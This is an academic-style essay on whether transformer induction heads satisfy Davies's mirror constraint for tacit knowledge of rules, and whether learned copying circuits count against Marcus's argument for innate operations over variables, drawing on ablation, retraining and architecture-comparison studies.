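Davies saw that evidence from brain damage could be misleading. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes an example in which a speaker stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in separate cells of a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell needs two nutrients, one supplied row by row and the other column by column. If the supply to one row or column fails, the speaker loses ten sentences that share a word. The word theory predicts the same loss, even though the grid contains only a list.

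According to Davies, the problem is that the supply lines are not sensitive to the information in the cells, so he added a test of revision. Suppose the speaker discovers from one sentence that "a" refers to Harry after all. If the speaker has an axiom for "a", the correction will affect all ten sentences that contain "a", but in the grid it will change only one cell. The test can also distinguish the word theory from the predicate theory. If the speaker changes how "F" combines with names, the change should spread to "G" only if one axiom covers both.

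*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there could not be a similar counterexample to the revision test. A grid with a device that copied each correction along its row would pass the test, so a counterexample seems easy to construct. We are in a better position with transformers because we can also examine the calculation itself.

### Three theories of induction

Evans and Davies did not discuss induction heads, and Budding's main example is a model's memory for facts, so the following application is not theirs. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, we can compare three theories that make the same predictions:

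- The pair theory has 2.5 billion axioms, such as "after 'cat sat … cat', predict 'sat'".
- The first-token theory has 50,000 axioms, such as "after 'cat B … cat', predict B, whatever B is".
- The general theory has one axiom, "after 'A B … A', predict B, whatever A and B are".

The theories differ in what should happen when we interfere with the model:

| Change to the model | Pair theory | First-token theory | General theory |
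|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the mechanism behind one axiom | One pair fails | All pairs that begin with one token fail | All pairs fail |
| Give "cat" a new input embedding, unlike that of any other token | Predictions after "cat" fail | Predictions after "cat" fail | Predictions after "cat" survive, because the new embedding still matches itself |
| Train the circuit not to repeat "sat" after "cat sat … cat" | Only this pair changes | Other pairs that begin with "cat" change too | Pairs such as "dog slept" change too |

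The prediction about the new embedding assumes that the head's matrices can still read it. The model would also need a new output vector for "cat" before it could copy "cat" itself.

The pair theory is easy to reject because a head has too few weights to store 2.5 billion independent axioms. In a model with 768 numbers per position, a head with vectors of 64 numbers has 4 × 64 × 768 weights, or about 197,000. Models also complete random pairs that were almost certainly not in their training data, much as someone who has learned "Fa" and "Gb" can understand "Fb".

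### Disabling heads and changing embeddings

The choice between the first-token theory and the general theory is harder. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models and tested them on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

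Davies's grid shows why a large loss of this kind is weak evidence for the general theory, even though the theory predicts it. If a head contained 50,000 separate entries, one for each first token, disabling the head would remove them all at once, much as cutting off every nutrient would empty the whole grid. So the ablation shows that the heads are necessary for most of this ability, but not whether they contain one axiom or many.

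Experiments with unfamiliar items are more informative, because a circuit cannot have learned an axiom for a token that was absent from training. Singh and colleagues' network matched characters from 100 new classes. Lazić and colleagues' transformers with frozen random vectors could repeat symbols that never occurred in training. This is close to the test of giving a token a new embedding. Both results favour the general theory for these small networks.

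Released language models fail on some undertrained tokens and not on others, but the best-documented failures are not the ones predicted by the first-token theory, which has an axiom for each token. That theory implies that a model might be unable to continue after a particular A, whereas these failures occur when the model has to output a particular B. Much of the problem also seems to come from the tokens' own vectors.

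A better description of these models might therefore resemble Evans's word theory, with one general axiom for induction and a separate entry for each token that gives its input and output vectors. A faulty entry would affect one token wherever it had to be copied, while damage to the heads would affect all tokens.

### Retraining on one pair

The revision test is less favourable to the general theory. None of the ablation studies described so far includes it, but we can calculate roughly what would happen. Let $W$ be the head's OV matrix, and let $w_t$ and $u_t$ be the input and output vectors of a token $t$, all of length 1. If we penalise the head for copying $t$, one step of training changes the matrix by

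$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, w_t^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $g$ is the direction in which training suppresses the output. This direction is mostly that of $u_t$. For another token $s$, the support that it gives itself changes by

$$u_s^\top \Delta W\, w_s = -\eta\,(u_s^\top g)(w_t^\top w_s)$$

If the two tokens' input vectors have a cosine of 0.1, and so do their output vectors, $s$ loses about 1 per cent as much support as $t$. With one-hot vectors, $s$ loses nothing.

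In the hand-built circuit for x y z x, for example, the OV table multiplies each token by ten. If each entry can change separately, training might reduce the number for y to eight and leave those for x and z at ten. The circuit would then respond to correction as if it had a separate axiom for each token it copies. But if the table is a single adjustable number times the identity matrix, reducing the number for y to eight also reduces those for x and z to eight. Before the retraining, the two versions make the same predictions, and disabling the head has the same effect on both.

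Muşat and colleagues' restricted model, in which they trained only three quantities, is like the version with a single number. Their full model would probably behave more like the version with separate entries, because training on one pair would break the symmetry between items in the original data.

The general theory may therefore be a better description of how a circuit works than of how training would revise it. This counts against the theory by Davies's standard, but perhaps not heavily. Gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current example, and it has no separate step for reconsidering a rule after a mistake about one pair. A person who hears an exception to a rule may also memorise the exception and keep the rule, as English speakers do with "sang". The result of retraining would depend on both the learning procedure and what the circuit had already learned.

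### One rule in many heads

If a model has a causal common factor for induction, it is usually a group of heads rather than a single head. In GPT-2 small, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* attributes 94.7 per cent of the improvement on repeated random strings to a group of 30 heads, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for comparable random groups. The result held in six models, up to the size of Pythia-2.8B. But in the larger models the group could include more than half the heads in a layer, so we learn little about how the group works from finding that it matters.

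Heads can also compensate for one another. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), researchers disabled one to ten induction heads. On tasks with simple surface patterns, disabling three heads improved performance, but the benefit faded as they disabled more. On tasks where the repetition was in meaning, the model seemed able to recover from losing some of the heads. A head may therefore help cause a prediction in the intact model even if the model could make the same prediction without it.

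Several heads that do the same copying can still implement a single rule, just as a program with two copies of an instruction applies one rule even if it uses both. If the heads instead divided the work by token, for example with one copying names and another copying numbers, the mirror constraint would favour a theory with an axiom for each class of tokens over the general theory. Olsson and colleagues allowed that some heads may specialise in this way. Average scores on random strings cannot distinguish the two cases, but researchers could disable one head at a time and record which tokens the model then fails to copy.

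Budding adds that a causal common factor should take part in all transitions of its type and in no others. Induction heads do not always meet this condition. Feucht and colleagues found that disabling concept induction heads in OLMo-2-7b also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token induction heads also made the model worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms. They suggest that the token and concept routes may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion.

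MLP layers cause a similar difficulty. *Reading Without a Reader* found that copying can depend as much on the MLP layer next to the strongest induction head as on the head itself. That layer presumably also helps with many predictions unrelated to copying.

The requirement that a common factor take part in nothing else seems too strict. A computer uses the same copy instruction for spell-checking and accounting, and we don't conclude that it lacks a general copying operation. In the passage Budding quotes, Davies asks only whether one component mediates the transitions that share a pattern. The test for induction is whether the heads do the same thing for every pair of tokens, whatever else they do.

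### Davies's doubts about distributed networks

Davies denied that networks with distributed representations, in which many units together represent each item, could have tacit knowledge. He required that a system's inputs and outputs represent something, that the system contain a causal common factor, and that inputs of the same type share a physical property that engages this factor. Davies calls the shared property syntactic, in a sense unrelated to grammar.

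He thought distributed networks fail the shared-property condition. The pattern of activity for "coffee" may differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If no property is common to all the inputs about coffee, nothing ensures that they all engage the same mechanism.

Budding replies that the condition is too demanding for language models. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings need only have vectors that are close together, so that the model processes them in similar ways. As evidence that models do this, she cites a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited one MLP layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts, as we would expect if the model used one mechanism for all its statements about the tower's location.

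Budding presents this as preliminary evidence. Some edits failed to carry over or affected other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so Meng and colleagues' method for locating a fact may not identify its common factor.

The input embedding of "cat" is identical in every text, so all inputs containing "cat" share a property even by Davies's original standard. Budding's weaker condition is therefore unnecessary for induction at the input. She describes a word embedding as containing information about the word's context, but in a transformer this is true only of later states.

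His worry applies again deeper in the network. The record of "cat" shares a vector with "sat" in one text and with "slept" in another, so if a trained head cannot completely separate the two tokens in each vector, its keys will be similar but not identical. Budding's weaker condition is useful here as long as the differences are too small to change which position the head attends to.

Induction, however, should not depend on closeness in meaning. "Cat" and "dog" may have similar embeddings, but the head must not confuse them. "Cat sat … cat" and "seven blue … seven" should engage the same mechanism, although they share only the relation that the current token is the same as an earlier token's predecessor. The head responds to this relation with a high match score. If relations between positions count as properties of the input, this seems to be the kind of shared property that Davies wanted.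 The relation between the parts of "P and Q" has a similar role in a classical machine.

### The comparison with look-up tables

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's test counterintuitively groups distributed networks with look-up tables. If Davies is right about networks, neither has the common factor the test requires. Yet a network uses the same weights for many inputs, whereas a table has a separate entry for each. Schröder proposes a modified test, which he connects with the idea that one physical state can underlie several dispositions. For instance, the structure of a metal makes it conduct both heat and electricity.

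Suppose a head uses the same few matrices for all 50,000 tokens but copies some much less reliably than others. It may not fully fit the general theory, but it also differs from a table with 50,000 independent entries, because changing one weight would affect many tokens. A test that allowed for degrees would describe this head better than a test with only two possible results, one common factor or none.

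Schröder also argues that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to show that a system has a language of thought. That seems right for induction, because a high match score can engage the right mechanism without being the kind of structured representation that Fodor and Pylyshyn require. An induction circuit could therefore pass Davies's test without settling their dispute.

### Whether the axioms add anything

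Wright accepts that evidence about learning and loss is significant, but asks why it should favour the word theory. We could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single state helps cause the responses to all the sentences containing "a". This describes the same causes without any axiom about what "a" refers to.

The objection is hard to answer for a language that will never have more than 100 sentences. Induction is different because vocabularies can grow. If we add a token and give it suitable vectors, the general theory predicts that the circuit will copy it, while a list of existing pairs predicts nothing about it, even if we also specify that one mechanism handles every pair on the list.

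Wright also notices that Evans describes only 20 states, although the word theory has 21 axioms. The extra axiom, for combination, seems to describe nothing further, because anyone with the right dispositions for all the names and predicates can already combine them. In a transformer, the attention heads are the physical counterpart of the corresponding axiom, and disabling them can stop the copying without changing any of the tokens' vectors.

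Wright also objects that Evans's definitions are circular, because they explain understanding a name in terms of understanding predicates, and understanding a predicate in terms of understanding names. An induction head's two parts, the QK and OV circuits, avoid this problem because researchers can study them separately.

Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. We could write a program that uses what a pigeon can sense to work out which way it should fly. We would then explain the pigeon's ability by showing how its body carries out such a program, without supposing that the pigeon believes any of the steps. Wright thinks that speakers might similarly "embody" the information in a theory of meaning, and he sees no reason why each axiom must correspond to exactly one physical state.

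This suits a rule that many heads carry out together. But Wright admits we still need an account of what it is to embody information. Without some version of the mirror constraint, it is hard to see why a model should embody the general theory of induction rather than the first-token theory, since the two make the same predictions.

### Whether it is knowledge

Evans did not think tacit knowledge was belief. In his example, a rat that has fallen ill after eating something learns to avoid it. A person who believes a substance is poisonous can also use that belief to warn their family, poison an enemy, or build up resistance by taking small doses. Tacit knowledge of a language is more like the rat's disposition, because it is used only in speaking and understanding. Evans calls it "inferentially insulated" from the rest of what a person thinks.

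*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge of such a theory is not knowledge of any kind, because speakers can have it without grasping the theory's concepts or having any reason to accept the theory. Budding sets this dispute aside and keeps the term "tacit knowledge" for its role in causal explanation.

An induction head's information is at least as isolated as the rat's. The head can use it for little besides raising the logits of certain tokens. A chatbot trained on text about induction heads may also be able to state the rule, but that ability need not be connected to the heads that carry out the rule. If knowledge requires beliefs or reasons, the circuit does not know the rule.

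The circuit might have tacit knowledge of a rule in a weaker sense. Drayson's *The psychology of implicit knowledge* describes the view that some implicit knowledge is built into the way a system processes information, without being represented at all. Her examples include Daniel Dennett's chess program, which "knows" to get its queen out early, and Fodor's suggestion that people may have the rules of inference in this way. An induction circuit represents the tokens it compares and copies, but not the rule for doing so. If Fodor is right, a person who infers Q from P and "if P then Q" likewise represents the premises but not the rule of inference.

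## Whether learned induction heads count against innate rules

A transformer starts with random weights, so it has no induction heads at first. Training then gives it a circuit that compares and copies almost any familiar token. Marcus has argued since 2001 that people are probably born with the machinery for such operations, because the networks he studied could not learn them. Induction heads look like a counterexample, unless the transformer's design already includes what Marcus thinks is innate.

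### The argument for innate machinery

Nativists believe that much of the mind's structure develops without learning. Their argument about copying runs roughly as follows:

1. People freely generalise copying and similar operations to new items.
2. They could not do this without operations over variables.
3. Networks trained by gradient descent do not acquire such operations beyond their training space.
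4. So people must have the machinery for these operations before they start to learn.

Marcus (2001), in *The Algebraic Mind*, calls this a learnability argument, meaning that one reason to think something is innate is that nobody can explain how a child could learn it. He compares it with an argument by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. A child who watches things fall can learn that unsupported objects fall only if the child can already tell that the object that lost its support is the one that fell. Similarly, examples of copying may not help a learner that cannot represent "whatever came first".

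The conclusion follows only if no other kind of learner could do better than the networks in premise 3, so the argument was always open to a counterexample from a different kind of network. Marcus had tested one family, which spread each variable over several nodes and learned each weight separately. He acknowledges that such evidence can rule out a class of models but can never prove the alternative right. In *Relations between Variables*, he also mentions an attempt to develop a learning procedure without the limitation of these networks.

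The evidence that people generalise freely also supports nativism less than it once seemed to. Marcus never claimed that the infant experiment proved innateness. Newborns can recognise their mother's language within days, and nobody thinks they are born knowing which language it is. When an ability appears early, that only limits how much time and experience a child could have needed to learn it. Since larger studies have not reproduced the infant result, the safest evidence comes from adults, who have had years to learn to generalise this way.

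Marcus has better evidence of innate rules in insects. Honeybees that have seen the sun only in the afternoon can estimate its position at other times of day, and even at night. Two biologists, Dickinson and Dyer, trained an ordinary network on part of the day and found that it was accurate only for those hours. They could explain the bees' behaviour with a simple calculation from the sun's last known position, the time since then and its estimated rate of movement. If bees do calculate this way, evolution can build a rule over numeric variables into a brain. But this rule only estimates the sun's position, so it is weak evidence on whether people are born able to copy arbitrary items.

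*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a connectionist essay from 2026, argues instead that people learn classical symbol manipulation with effort. Its author once taught volunteers basic group theory through examples, and they performed near chance when asked to infer the general rules. That is good evidence that formal reasoning is hard, but repeating the made-up word "blicket" is easy, so the result does little to challenge the premise about copying.

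### What Marcus takes to be innate

Marcus thinks that children are born with what they need to represent and learn rules such as "add '-ed' to form the past tense", but not with the rules themselves. They start with a format for variables, a set of operations on variables, and a way of combining those operations. He also includes formats for structured combinations and for telling individuals from kinds. He compares this to a microprocessor, which has registers and basic instructions before anyone writes a program for it.

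Marcus suggests that genes could build this machinery without specifying every connection. In fruit flies, one master gene sets off a cascade that may involve 2,500 others and produces an entire eye. Similar cascades might build the brain's equivalent of a register. He admits that this is speculative, but Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) pursue the idea in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*. They propose that part of the hippocampus, whose wiring develops partly under genetic control, could bind values to variables.

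Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to machines. He describes cognition as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for innate algorithms, $r$ for innate formats of representation, $k$ for innate knowledge and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and only a minimal $a$, such as a procedure for adjusting weights. Marcus lists ten things he thinks AI systems may need built in, including operations over variables. When he presented the list in a 2017 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate.

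Marcus's recent statements are mostly about what AI needs, regardless of whether it is learned or built in. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he still calls explicit variables and operations over them indispensable. Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that larger models and more data will not be enough. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told *Nature* that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is "probably a mistake", in a remark quoted by *Scientific American*. None of this settles whether training can produce operations over variables, which is the issue for induction heads.

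Marcus's opponents don't believe in a blank slate either. In *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book that Marcus criticises at length, Elman and his co-authors write that they "are not empiricists" and that biology plays a major role in behaviour. According to Marcus, they allow innate differences in a network's general layout, such as the number of layers, but not detailed circuits under tight genetic control. Both sides could therefore accept that a transformer's design counts as innate, but they would disagree about whether it amounts to machinery for rules.

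### What a transformer has before training

Before training, a transformer already has several features that make an induction circuit easier to learn:

- **The same weights at every position.** If a head learns to match "cat" at position 10, it can also match "cat" at position 500. Marcus's networks had to learn about each position separately.
- **Multiplication of one token's vector with another's.** A head's score depends on the query and the key together.
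- **Values that pass through linearly.** Once the attention weights are fixed, the head moves information from the chosen position in the same way whatever the token is.
- **One embedding table for all positions.** Both occurrences of "cat" start with the same vector, so the model has something in common to detect.
- **Information about position.** Even without positional embeddings, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Most designs add more information than this.

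The multiplication matters because addition alone cannot detect sameness. Suppose a network scored a pair of tokens by adding a number for the first to a number for the second, so that $s(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)$. Then for any two tokens x and y,

$$s(x,x) + s(y,y) = s(x,y) + s(y,x)$$

The network therefore could not give both matching pairs higher scores than both mismatched pairs. A network with hidden layers can, but it has to build the comparison from learned weights. An attention head starts with a product of two vectors and only has to learn which parts of them to compare.

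A new transformer still has no previous-token heads, no matching and no copying. If the query and key matrices start as independent random numbers centred on zero, a token's score with itself is zero on average, the same as its score with any other token. The head's output is likewise no more likely to raise the logit of the token it attends to than to lower it. We can compare the untrained model with the three things that Marcus thinks people need for rules:

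| What Marcus thinks is innate | Nearest equivalent in an untrained transformer | What training has to add |
|---|---|---|
| A format for variables | A separate vector at each position | A way to tell the current token from its predecessor within one vector |
| Operations on variables | Multiplying queries by keys, and moving values | Matching identical tokens, and copying |
| A way to combine operations | Layers that read from and write to the same residual stream | The link between the previous-token head and the induction head |

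The design supplies more help with matching than with copying, because some models store a token's input and output vectors in separate tables.

If a model has separate tables for input and output vectors, it cannot learn to copy tokens that were never the right answer in training. Suppose Y and Z are two such tokens. Swapping their initial output vectors would only swap their final ones, because training treats all wrong answers alike. Averaged over random starting weights, the model therefore gives Z as much probability as Y after A Y … A, even though only Y is right. The proof fails if one table serves for both input and output, since the swap would then change the input vectors too.

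A model can copy tokens that it never had to output only if some link between a token's input and output exists before training. This gives nativists a little support, but the link is much simpler than a copy instruction. The model only needs to represent a token the same way when it reads it and when it produces it.

### Which premise fails

Induction heads are evidence against premise 3. Gradient descent can produce an operation that matches and copies tokens in combinations absent from the training data. In small transformers with frozen token vectors, this operation also works on symbols that never occurred in training. The premise was true of the networks Marcus tested, but it is false as a claim about gradient descent in general.

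Ordinary language models do less well because they often fail to output undertrained tokens. A nativist could say that they still have not met Marcus's standard. But people may not meet it either in the "a blicket is a" example. Hadley (2001) points out in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns* that "blicket" is a new word made of familiar sounds and letters. Someone who has learned to repeat those sounds can say "blicket" without going outside their training space. A language model can do much the same by copying the word as several familiar tokens. If we allow people to build new words from familiar parts, we should allow the model to as well.

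Hadley agrees with Marcus that this kind of success is a challenge for connectionism, but for a different reason. People who see "Rose biffle biffle zarple zarple rose" and "Frog biffle biffle zarple zarple frog", for example, can complete "Blicket biffle biffle …" within seconds. Hadley argues that connections between neurons cannot reorganise that fast for a new pattern, so people must be using skills they already have. He challenges connectionists to show that a single network without classical symbols could do such a task as a side effect of earlier training on other things.

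A language model reading a prompt is in the same position, since its weights do not change. A literal induction head can supply "zarple" after "Blicket biffle biffle", but it gets the last word wrong. The final "zarple" was previously followed by "rose" and "frog", so the head would promote those instead of "blicket". The heads that Yang and colleagues found in larger models, which pass on an item's role in a pattern, are better suited to this. They may not fully meet Hadley's challenge. He requires that earlier training included no task with the same structure, and billions of words of text contain many kinds of repetition. He also thinks that a network of separate modules exchanging data has much in common with classical AI, and one could describe attention heads that way.

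### Learning a rule or selecting one

If premise 3 is false, it may be because a general-purpose architecture learned a rule over variables from data, which is the interpretation LeCun's side would favour. Or the architecture may already supply variable binding, and training only selects one of the rules it makes available.

Marcus's network with a single connection fits the second description. Training can determine whether it copies or doubles numbers but cannot make it store a list of exceptions, and nobody would say it learned to have variables.

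A transformer has much more freedom, because the same weights that could implement copying could also store facts about which tokens go together. With some training data, they do. Chan and colleagues' models memorised labels when the data made that easier than using the earlier context, and many of Li and Webb's small networks learned which role each token usually played instead of forming a general label. Since the architecture allows both outcomes, the data must affect whether a model learns a rule at all, as well as which rule it learns.

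Nativists can still point out how much the design contributes. Marcus made this criticism of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that supposedly learned Go from a blank slate. The programmers had built in its rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and layers that recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. He adds that nearly every neural network contains innate assumptions that its designers don't describe as such.

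The criticism applies to transformers too. Marcus's list of ten includes translational invariance, or treating a pattern alike wherever it occurs, which transformers largely achieve by sharing weights across positions. The list also includes the distinction between a type and its individual instances. A transformer has one embedding for the word "cat" but a separate vector for each occurrence of it. Engineers adopted these features because they work, somewhat as evolution preserves useful structures. Marcus sees evolution as a way of building knowledge into a system before the system learns anything, and he rejects the reply that evolution is itself a form of learning.

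However, sharing weights and keeping separate vectors also help with many tasks that don't involve rules. If every helpful design feature counts as innate machinery for symbols, nativism becomes true of almost any successful learner, including those that Elman and his co-authors would accept. To decide between the two interpretations, we need to know which features are necessary.

### Copying without attention

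Recurrent networks are a useful comparison to transformers because they read a text one token at a time and store what they retain from it in a memory of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba are newer and have the same limitation. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position, so its memory grows with the text.

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved how much this matters. If a fixed memory has $|S|$ possible states, the chance that the model correctly copies a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ is less than

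$$\frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A memory of 1,000 bits can hold about 212 random letters. For 220 letters, the chance that it allows a perfect copy is below one in ten billion. By contrast, a two-layer transformer can be built to copy strings of up to $D^n$ tokens, with vectors whose size grows only in proportion to $n \log D$. It finds where the last $n$ tokens appeared earlier in the text and outputs the token that followed them, so it fails only if some sequence of $n$ tokens occurs twice.

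The theorem concerns capacity, and we would not normally treat a limit on capacity as evidence that a system lacks a rule. But Jelassi and colleagues also found differences in learning. When they trained models on random strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers, and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, did not learn the task. When they trained models on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while that of the transformers declined more gradually.

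The transformers' performance on longer strings depended on another built-in feature, the way they represent position. Those with rotary attention did much worse than those with no added position information. The best had some heads that could attend only to the last few tokens and others that could attend to the whole text regardless of distance. These models copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly, although they had trained only on copying problems of length 50 or less. It is hard to attribute this result to learning alone, because how general an operation the transformers learned from the same data depended on their design.

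Comparing and copying don't require attention, however. In another task, Jelassi and colleagues gave the models a short sequence and a string that contained it, and the models had to output what followed the sequence in the string. When the sequence came first, Mamba and the LSTM could ignore everything that didn't match, and they generalized perfectly to longer strings. They even outperformed some of the transformers. When the sequence came last, they had to remember the whole string and did badly. This suggests that Mamba and the LSTM can learn a general lookup operation but often lack the memory to use it. The experiments used only familiar letters, so they don't show whether the operation would extend to new ones.

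Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined the inner workings of such networks in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained models on lists like "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", followed by a letter whose number the model had to give. Each list had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 items. At the largest size tested, transformers gave the right answer an average probability of 100 per cent. Mamba gave it 90 per cent, and two other designs without attention gave it 30 and 1 per cent.

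Mamba's success depended on a built-in short convolution, which mixes information from each position with information from the few before it. Mamba failed to learn the task when the convolution covered only the current position, but succeeded when it covered two. Two positions are enough to link each item to its predecessor, which a transformer must learn to do with a previous-token head. A later theoretical paper, *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026), also relies on a convolution of width two to show how a single layer of a simplified Mamba can solve such tasks.

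The results so far favour the view that the architecture supplies the crucial part, but another experiment by Arora and colleagues is evidence against it. They used a task in which a simple grammar arranged items in a tree, so related items were not always next to each other. Mamba learned this task without the convolution, and gave the right answer a probability of 93.4 per cent. When the researchers corrupted an item and then restored the original information at its partner's position in the second layer, most of the performance returned. So Mamba had learned to store the link there, as an induction circuit does, with no previous-token mechanism built in. The task had only 20 symbols and some pairs were more common than others, so memorised statistics may have helped.

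The comparison is stronger evidence against the need for innate operations on variables than against the need for an innate format for them. Different designs can learn to link items and look them up, which counts against Marcus's claim that these operations have to be innate. But every design that did well had some built-in way to keep items apart and to let one affect how the model uses another. Even Mamba calculates from each token what to write into its memory and what to read from it, which resembles the use of keys and queries.

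### Two minutes of speech and billions of tokens

The infants in Marcus's experiment heard two minutes of speech, in which they were supposed to detect one new pattern with abilities they already had. The equivalent for a language model is reading a prompt, so comparing those two minutes with the billions of tokens in a model's training data exaggerates the infants' advantage. Llama-3.1 70B needed only two examples to solve almost all of Yang and colleagues' ABA and ABB problems.

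We should compare the model's training with everything that shaped the infant beforehand, including evolution and seven months of experience. An infant who heard 20,000 words a day would have heard about 4 million by that age. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads begin to form after about 46 million tokens in models trained with fairly small batches, roughly ten times the infant's total. Larger batches require far more tokens, and learning to copy over long distances can take billions. The difference is still large, but for the basic circuit it may be less extreme than the size of a full training run suggests.

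How early the ability appears matters more. Marcus cites a 2012 study suggesting that newborns can detect when syllables repeat. If so, they must have learned it from muffled speech in the womb or not learned it at all. Given what happened to the result with seven-month-olds, it would be worth repeating the newborn study with many more infants before relying on it.

Even if children have such an ability at birth, induction heads remain a counterexample to the premise about gradient descent. They show that one kind of system can learn to match and copy, which removes a reason for thinking that all systems must have these operations built in. But they don't show that children learn these operations. As Marcus points out, evolution sometimes builds in what an animal could have learned, because learning can be slow or dangerous. A young ibex on a cliff, for example, could fall while learning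 to walk.

### An experiment to separate the interpretations

Marcus describes a strategy of starting with a working system and removing its innate parts until it fails. For induction, researchers could train small transformers on the same data, changing one feature in each. One version would have different weights at each position, and another would have a different embedding table at each position. A third would replace the product of query and key with a sum, and a fourth would use separate tables for input and output.

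The test should use tokens withheld from training, first in the place of A and then in the place of B. The researchers would freeze the token vectors at distinct random values so that damage to them could not hide the result. They would also have to train each version on increasing amounts of data. If a version eventually copied withheld tokens, the feature it lacked would only have made learning faster. If it copied familiar tokens perfectly but stayed at chance on withheld ones, however much data it received, the feature would be part of what makes a rule over variables possible. The argument about swapping Y and Z already implies that copying with separate tables would fail in this way.

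The researchers should also keep the architecture fixed and change the rule. Some models would have to output a partner that the researchers had randomly assigned to B, instead of copying B. No general rule gives the right partner for a new token, so a model could only memorise the pairs. If an architecture only selected among rules over variables, it should fail at this task, as Marcus's single connection would. If it learned the arbitrary pairs as readily as it learned to copy, it would have no built-in preference for copying, and we could attribute its copying to the training data.
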